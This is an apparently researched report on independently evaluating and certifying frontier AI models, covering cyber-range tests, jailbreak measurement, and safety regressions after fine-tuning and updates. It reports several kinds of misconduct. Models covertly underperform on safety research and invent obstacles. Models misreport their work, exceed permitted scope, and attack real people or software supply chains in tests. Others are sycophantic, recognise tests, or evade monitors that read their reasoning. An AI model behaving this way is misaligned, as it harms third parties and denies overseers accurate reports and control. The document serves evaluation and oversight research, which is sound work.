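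Other industries have ways to handle this problem. In company mergers, a "clean team" reads the other side's secrets in an isolated room or computer system and takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Evaluators could likewise work at the developer's offices on monitored machines. Brundage and colleagues also mention that Anthropic, AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried out secure enclaves, hardware meant to keep each side's secrets from the other while the test runs. As of January 2026, these trials had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

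Evaluators, too, need to keep their material secret, because a developer that sees the test questions can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next score will mean little. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's material without consent. They also suggest planting distinctive "canary" data in the tests, so that evaluators can later detect whether a model was trained on them.

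Evaluators must also protect everyone else from the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July with open internet access and some filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October, American agencies led by the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, published voluntary guidance on securing test environments. The obvious precaution is to disconnect the test from the internet, but this makes it less realistic, since a real attacker's model could look things up and download tools.

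### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator can only be as confident as its access and time allow. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expressed this as four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates they give are rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the evaluator gets | What could still go unnoticed | Estimated cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
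| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, filters that can be switched off, some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in whatever the evaluator did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
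| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods unknown even to well-funded experts | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

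The levels differ most in how much the evaluator relies on the company's claims. At AAL-1, the evaluator mostly accepts them. At AAL-2, the evaluator relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes that nobody is trying to deceive it. AAL-4 is meant to convince a reader who expects cheating, such as one government checking another's compliance with a treaty.

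Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is clearly feasible today. AAL-2 seems feasible for a developer willing to open its records, and embedding evaluators inside the developer for a period could provide much of the access it needs. The top two levels still require research. Their projected dates assumed that large investments would start soon after January 2026, so they are best read as the earliest plausible dates.

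A favourable certificate issued now would therefore carry limited or, at best, moderate assurance. Neither is designed to catch a company that lies well.

### Bringing out what the model can do

With the terms agreed, the evaluator tries to find the most the model can do. Poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe, so the evaluator removes refusals, supplies suitable tools and gives the model plenty of time. Time matters a lot. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated networks in April 2026, it let the model use up to 100 million tokens, or word fragments. Performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more computation.

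AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a good example of a capability test. AISI tested the two models against a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately weak path for models to find, so nobody knew in advance whether there was a way in.

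Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. The fictional company does sensitive research and runs three separate Windows domains, for corporate, management and research use. It has sensible defences, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that protects individual machines. The model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. Its task was to gain administrative control of the research domain by recovering a scrambled version of the administrator's password. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this objective.

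GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier networks.

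A second evaluator found a similar jump with different tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement between the two evaluators is better evidence than more runs of either test, because two separate tests are less likely to share a design mistake.

AISI misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as machines already inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into an outer computer. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as saying that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". AISI plans to test models starting both outside and inside the network in future.

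Several other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. No security team was watching or responding. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and had not applied the latest security patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But it lacked the neglected old equipment that makes many real networks easy to enter. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. He also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

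Other conditions probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI ran the tests without internet access or human help, and it acknowledged that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI presents the results as a minimum. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a budget of 70 million would have turned about half of its successes into failures.

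### What a clean result is worth

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which is good evidence of what it can do there. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. Proving that something does not happen takes many more trials.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

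(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. With no failures in 300 trials, an evaluator can support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 trials with no failures. A single failure in 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how many people use the system. If it receives 100,000 dangerous requests a month, that rate would allow 100 harmful answers. The cost of trials also varies widely. An evaluator can send 3,000 short questions to a chatbot cheaply, but 3,000 runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to about $500,000 in model usage. Evaluators will therefore tend to have tight bounds for short conversations and loose ones for long autonomous tasks, where a failure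 could do far more damage.

The bound also assumes that the evaluator counts every trial. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, so a developer who can repeat the series and submit the best one will eventually pass. Fixing the number of trials and the pass mark beforehand prevents this. If an evaluator wants to stop early to save money, the calculation has to allow for that.

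Trials are also often not independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 questions and asks each one 100 times. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the question, the 3,000 trials provide little more information than 30 would, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

Even independent trials support conclusions only about the kind of use they came from. Three thousand clean answers to typed questions in English give no bound on the failure rate for requests in Zulu, for questions hidden in an uploaded image, or for an agent that has been working for ten hours. An evaluator could draw trials at random from records of real use, with suitable privacy protection, but a new model has no such records, and its customers may use it differently from its predecessor.

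### Testing safeguards against people who adapt

The 3/*n* bound is least reliable when someone is trying to cause a failure, because attackers don't choose requests at random. They look for one that works, reuse it and share it. A phrase that defeats a filter every time may be so unusual that a million random requests would never include it.

Attackers can also retry. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Although 300 clean trials support a 1% bound for ordinary use, a moderately persistent attacker could still be very likely to succeed.

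An evaluator can't tell from a refusal rate alone whether a developer's safeguards would stop an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber "jailbreaks", or tricks for getting around safeguards, a large improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding within eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as monitoring accounts, that may stop someone before the eighth.

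The effort needed to find a working attack is a better measure. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting around a model's rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. An evaluator could similarly certify that a team of five specialists, given 40 hours each and knowledge of how the filters work, found no universal jailbreak. A reader could then judge whether likely attackers are better equipped than that team. One published trick could still make the finding obsolete by cutting the time needed for the next attack to seconds.

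The evaluator also has to test the safeguards as different users would encounter them. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk, so an evaluator who sends thousands of attacks from one account may be testing the strict version, while a real attacker opens a new account each time. If the developer exempts evaluators' accounts from monitoring, the evaluator may instead face weaker safeguards than an attacker would. Ideally the evaluator would test from several types of account, including some the developer's monitoring staff cannot recognise as the evaluator's.

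The test should also include old attacks. OpenAI repeats known attacks to check that they still fail, which is called regression testing, and also runs new automated attacks. Repeating old attacks takes little effort and catches careless mistakes, but every developer will defend against the attacks it knows about, so the evaluator adds most by bringing attacks the developer has not seen.

### Reviewing the developer's own evidence

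Outside evaluators can't repeat every test a large developer has run, so most assessments will rely partly on the developer's own tests. The evaluator can ask for a full list of these, including those with unflattering results, then choose a sample and rerun it. Rerunning the tests has much less value if the developer chooses the sample.

Repeating a company's test confirms that the company reported it honestly, but not that it chose the right test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true, since a model can improve on average and get worse in one kind of situation. But a certifier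 who only repeated OpenAI's tests would have missed the increase in attacks.

Developers' evidence is easier to believe when it counts against them. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and AISI later concluded that its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. A company may still have commercial reasons to make such an announcement, because it also advertises how capable the product is.

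For a framework claim, the review is the main part of the work. The evaluator compares the dates on test results with the date of the release decision, reads what the decision-makers received, and asks staff in different departments how the decision was made. If the company withholds a document without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the evaluator draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Leaving the topic out of the report instead would reward the company for withholding the document.

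### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. Increasingly, models can tell the two apart, or try to, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model might behave well because it has noticed signs of a test, such as an implausibly convenient set of files or a company with no history.

More trials don't help if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test. It will pass 3,000 trials as easily as 30, and the 3/*n* bound on its failure rate will shrink however often it fails outside tests.

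Models can also make the opposite error and mistake real people or systems for part of a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the written reasoning of an agent that reached the live internet during the AISI test. The agent thought the software-sharing site GitHub was more likely to be "genuinely real", yet it appears to have concluded that the developers it was targeting there were part of the test. A model that makes this error may do things it would otherwise avoid, so bad behaviour in a test can be misleading too.

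How much this matters depends on the claim. It most weakens claims about what a model will choose to do, such as whether it will deceive its users. It weakens a claim that a model lacks a capability only if the model holds back. It doesn't affect a demonstrated capability, since a model that breaks into a network must be able to do so. Claims about filters that run as separate programs are also largely unaffected, as are findings about whether executives followed their own rules.

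Evaluators can make tests more realistic, examine a model's written reasoning, look for signs of test awareness in its internal computations, and compare its test behaviour with records of real use. Most of these methods need more than black-box access, and none can currently rule out such awareness. A verdict on a model's behaviour should therefore report how often the evaluator saw signs of test awareness and how it looked for them.

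### Writing the verdict

The evaluator should write down the pass mark before seeing any results. Expert intuition is a poor substitute for a written mark. According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. An evaluator who sets the mark afterwards will also find it hard not to set it where the client passes.

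The evaluator should choose among three verdicts: the model meets the standard, it does not, or the evidence is insufficient. The third is important because a commercial evaluator will feel pressure, as a launch date approaches, to treat finding no problems as proof that there are none. Brundage and colleagues say the report should state its scope, exclusions, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company should be able to correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, but not edit the conclusions.

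AISI did not issue a certificate for either Astra model, but its results could support a precise statement: between 10 and 13 November 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research domain of a hardened simulated network in 12 of 12 attempts. It worked without human help or the internet, with its cyber safeguards disabled, no active defenders and more initial access than the testers had intended.

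That is enough to refuse a certificate that the model lacks dangerous hacking capability. It supports the Critical rating less directly, because Zero Energy bears on the second part of OpenAI's definition, about new attacks on hardened targets, but gives little evidence on the first part, about finding flaws in many real critical systems.

An evaluator could not use the same results to certify the public product as safe or unsafe, because AISI had disabled the product's safeguards. Certifying those safeguards would have required a separate assessment in which attackers tried to get the same help from the finished product. The results also do not cover biological weapons or how OpenAI decided to release the model.

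GPT-5.6 Sol is the harder case, because its failures on Zero Energy could lead someone to wrongly certify it as safe. An evaluator could properly certify only that it did not complete this task with these tools and this budget. Even 12 failures in 12 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 22%, and an attacker could run it again. The model had also solved 34 of Irregular's challenges, and OpenAI had rated it "High", one step below Critical.

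## How fine-tuning and other updates change a model's safety

A certificate for one version of a model is weak evidence that the next version is safe. Researchers have repeatedly fine-tuned models on harmless material and found that the models then answered dangerous requests they used to refuse. Developers' own updates have had more mixed effects. Some make a model safer, some make it less safe, and several recent ones made it safer in some ways and less safe in others.

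### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Studies since 2023 have found that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can make it more likely to comply with dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The model gave harmful answers to about 6% of a set of dangerous requests before the training and about 32% afterwards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), citing this and another early study, notes that compliance sometimes reaches its ceiling after as few as 100 harmless examples.

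Models newer than GPT-3.5 have the same weakness. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models the same short course of training on up to five kinds of harmless material, then measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven standard tests. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less often than the originals.

| Model | Refusal rate before training | Change after maths (points) | After code | After general instructions | After medicine | After law |
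|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

The same training on code barely changed Qwen3 but removed most of the smaller Llama's refusals. Seth and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the smallest changes may be noise, but 11 of the 16 refusal rates fell by more than 15 points. Results also varied across the seven tests. After medical training, the larger Llama refused 79.5% of requests in one test and 22.1% in another, so an evaluator who used only the first might have approved the model.

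*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports a substantial loss of safety in the same Llama 3.1 model after training on the same collection of school maths problems, although harmful training data did more damage. Small differences in procedure may explain the conflicting results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly widely when they changed seemingly trivial details of the fine-tuning.

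Businesses mostly fine-tune a model for a particular job, and this can make the model less safe in ways specific to that job. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. The model was already poor at handling hostile prompts about fair lending, and it became worse after the training. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 8% to zero, and the share of its responses that cited characteristics such as sex or religion as reasons rose from 67% to 96%. General tests would have suggested a slight decline without revealing that the assistant was unfit for lending.

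Medical training also mostly reduced safety in the models tested. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger, so greater size gave no protection. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training reduced safety in three model families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) and consistently improved it in a fourth, UltraMedical, while the effect in a fifth, MedGemma, depended on the model's size. The UltraMedical result suggests that specialised training need not reduce safety if developers design it with safety in mind.

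Nearly all of these experiments used small open-weight models without commercial products' filters, so they don't measure how often fine-tuned versions of the strongest models fail. But the results are a good reason for an evaluator not to assume that a customer's private variant will refuse the same requests as the original model.

### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Weakened refusals matter mainly when someone makes a dangerous request, but fine-tuning can also make a model give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to its new training data. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost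 never did. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. This should worry anyone who hopes to judge an update by reading its training data, because a reviewer who counted the flawed programs in the two sets would have rated them equally risky.

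Other groups have since produced the effect with harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). It occurs across model families and sizes, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that it occurs even when the fine-tuning consists of a single "rank-1 adapter". An adapter is a small set of numbers that modifies the original weights. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. A rank-1 adapter replaces it with

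*W*′ = *W* + *b a*ᵀ

where *b* is a column of 4,096 numbers and *a*ᵀ is a row of 4,096. The whole change therefore takes only 8,192 numbers to specify, about 0.05% of the number in the grid.

One explanation is that the model learned something like a misbehaving character from its original training text, and narrow training on bad examples brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by manipulating the pattern of internal activity associated with the character. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because blocking the pattern reduced misalignment and adding it produced misalignment.

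Researchers still disagree about how to explain emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that most accounts depend on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals, and questions whether the behaviour is really "emergent" from the original model's point of view. The effect is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which scores for the same answers shifted substantially when the researchers changed the judge or the cut-off, and in which the usual score did not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The effect seems real, since many groups have reproduced it, but the reported percentages are much less reliable.

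Few developers would deliberately train a product on bad medical advice, but a large collection of code or customer messages can easily contain bad examples that nobody has noticed.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

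OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard behaviour tests of the update gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But no launch test measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good scores and the users' approval.

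OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was rewriting the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI later wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. It has since published safety documents for some incremental updates as well, including its August update to GPT-5.6.

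An outside evaluator who had only rerun OpenAI's tests would have approved the update too. The people who came closest to catching the fault relied on their impressions from using the model for a while, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on fixed pass marks.

### New instructions, same weights

Changed instructions caused a worse failure at xAI in July 2025, when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a software update late on 7 July had accidentally added outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model.

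That is the company's account, but it fits Grok's history. In February 2025, an xAI engineer told Grok to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. In May, after an unauthorised change to its instructions, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Users of X were the first to notice both changes. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. Changing a model's instructions doesn't alter its weights, so an evaluator who checked only the fingerprint of Grok's weights would have found nothing wrong.

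An instruction that sounds cautious can make a model's behavior worse. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of a fault its researchers noticed while using GPT-6 Astra. On safety research, the model added needless steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI then built matched coding tasks, describing some to the model as safety research and others as work to improve capabilities. The model met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capabilities tasks. The gap grew by half when the researchers added an instruction to be careful.

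OpenAI has no evidence that the model was being strategic. OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams suggested that it treats such tasks as questionable but avoids refusing them openly. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the fault as misalignment, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not have it.

### More capability without more training

Better supporting software can suddenly make a model far more capable. Infobae's *El récord de GPT-6 Astra en ARC-AGI-3 dependió de un ajuste clave* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.71% with the standard set-up on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that come without instructions. It scored 99.9% with a system that preserved what it had learned from one step to the next. The article cites ARC Prize, which verified the result.

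Suppose an evaluator tested a model without such a memory and certified that it could not complete some dangerous task. A customer who added one could make that finding false without changing the model's weights. Few tools will raise a score by 37 points, and solving puzzles is very different from building bioweapons. But developers and their customers are constantly improving this kind of supporting software, which developers call "scaffolding".

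More computing time can have the same effect, as AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed. Even a price cut matters a little. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the new Astra's tokens at 20% below its predecessor's price, so someone who could afford four attempts at a break-in could now afford five of the same length.

### How often updates make a model safer

OpenAI's last three versions of Astra show that a single update can have mixed results. GPT-6 Astra was clearly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in some respects. OpenAI found that it was much harder to jailbreak, including over longer interactions. The company also built a test based on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a hard or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its limits. OpenAI reports that, without safeguards, GPT-5.6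 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

That is a big improvement, but OpenAI had strong reasons to prepare for this problem. The same update also brought the covert underperformance on safety research and, in AISI's simulations, more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. OpenAI also reported in its safety documentation that the new model was less monitorable, which makes misbehaviour harder for overseers to detect.

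OpenAI's own tests caught a safety regression in the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company cancelled it before its planned October 2026 launch. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set and less reliable in reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

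GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release in November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In simulated workplace tasks, the company's launch announcement says, it took fewer improper actions. The exceptions are more troubling. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card on several of them:

- The model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work.
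- Resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, and OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response.
- The model showed more signs of recognising tests.
- In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

Steady scores are harder to trust when a model recognises tests more often, since its behaviour in ordinary use could get worse while the scores stay level. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, but its biology results look odd. Scores on OpenAI's less demanding biology tests fell slightly, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. thezvi suspects that the model held back in some of the tests, though differences between the tests could also explain the results.

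Comparing models from several companies is a better way to see how often updates help or harm safety. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 simulated jobs. Each job pressured the agent to meet a target and gave it a way to cheat. In one, the agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified, and it could edit the records of patients who did not.

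The rate of serious misbehaviour fell in five of the nine pairs and rose in four. Once the researchers allowed for chance, only two of these changes were clear, both increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5. In three other families (GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro), the average severity of the misbehaviour clearly fell. The remaining four pairs showed no clear change. Li and colleagues caution that their test cannot support a general safety certification, and they relied on AI judges without human checks.

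*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases in four model families, using text-only attacks and attacks involving images. The overall attack success rate rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. For GPT, text-only attacks became slightly less successful, while those involving images succeeded much more often.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Google's Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. The study used only three runs per model, so these results suggest a direction but don't establish it. The same researchers found that 1.4% to 7.9% of successful attacks on one generation worked on another, so a new model can resist nearly every old attack and still be vulnerable to new ones.

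| Study | What changed | Worse | No clear change, or mixed | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seth and colleagues | 16 harmless fine-tunes | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| *JMedEthicBench* | 2 medical fine-tunes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* | 5 families of medical fine-tunes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | 9 successor models | 2 | 4 | 3 (severity only) |
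| *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* | Successors in 4 families | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* | 2 steps between generations | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Safety declined in five comparisons of developers' own successor models, improved in six and changed unclearly in four. When others fine-tuned a model, safety declined in 16 of 23 comparisons and improved in one. The difference is probably because a developer normally repeats its safety training for a new model, while a customer adapting a model for tax advice normally doesn't. These counts are very rough, because the studies measure different things and researchers who study fine-tuning often look for damage.

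Most of these successors were also new generations. There is less evidence on smaller updates to the same product, and it is older, but it shows the same pattern. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared dated versions of two old OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. In both, an update increased harmful responses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a study that compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task and found both improvements and declines.

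### What predicts a dangerous change

Small updates can be unsafe. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples or with a rank-1 adapter can be enough to change a model's behaviour, and Grok's outdated instructions changed none of its weights. A rule that exempted updates below a certain size would have exempted some of the worst cases. Some of the largest changes, from one generation to the next, made models safer. None of these studies varied only the size of an update, so size may still have some influence.

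The subject of the training data is also a poor guide, since the same code examples had very different effects on Qwen3 and the smaller Llama. Broad instruction data had a more consistent effect, however, reducing refusals by at least 26 points in all four models that Seth and colleagues tested, the most consistent pattern in their results. Openly harmful data is a stronger warning sign, but its absence is weak evidence of safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have built training sets in which every example looks innocent but the resulting model is unsafe.

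Some subtler signs look more promising. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that refusals survive better when the new training data is less similar to the data used for the original safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Both methods need access that most outside evaluators lack, either to the safety-training data or the model's internals. Neither is ready to replace testing the updated model.

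Training that makes a model more persistent or more pleasing to users is a plausible warning sign in a developer's own updates. GPT-6.1 Astra became better at finishing tasks and worse at respecting limits, and GPT-4o became sycophantic after OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval. Two cases from one company can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to ask what an update rewarded. The evaluator also needs to test the final model with all the changes combined, since OpenAI thought each of the GPT-4o changes looked good separately.

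Some findings go out of date faster than others. If an evaluator has shown that a model can break into a hardened network, it is prudent to assume that its successor can too until someone shows otherwise. But if a model refuses dangerous requests or stays within its limits, evaluators should not assume that its successor will. Seth and colleagues conclude that developers should measure the loss of safety in each model they deploy rather than infer it from the kind of training. The present evidence supports that conclusion, although repeating a full assessment after every change would be far too expensive.

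## Deciding which updates need a new assessment

If a full assessment after every change costs too much, a certification scheme needs triggers, or rules for which updates require a new assessment. Developers and regulators have mostly based these on the calendar, the amount of training computation, gains in capability, changes to access, changes to safeguards, and incidents. Each trigger misses some updates that matter, and a developer can stay just below its threshold, so a workable scheme would have to combine several.

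### Time and computation

The simplest way to decide when to reassess a model is to set a fixed schedule. Anthropic's first policy, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, called for tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The company later changed the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a public risk report every three to six months, but not with each new model.

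A calendar rule is good at catching many small changes that add up, but not at catching problems quickly. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, so a six-monthly check would probably have missed it. If updates arrive at random times, a six-month rule leaves each one unexamined for three months on average, and a developer can extend that to nearly six months for its riskiest update by launching it just after a report.

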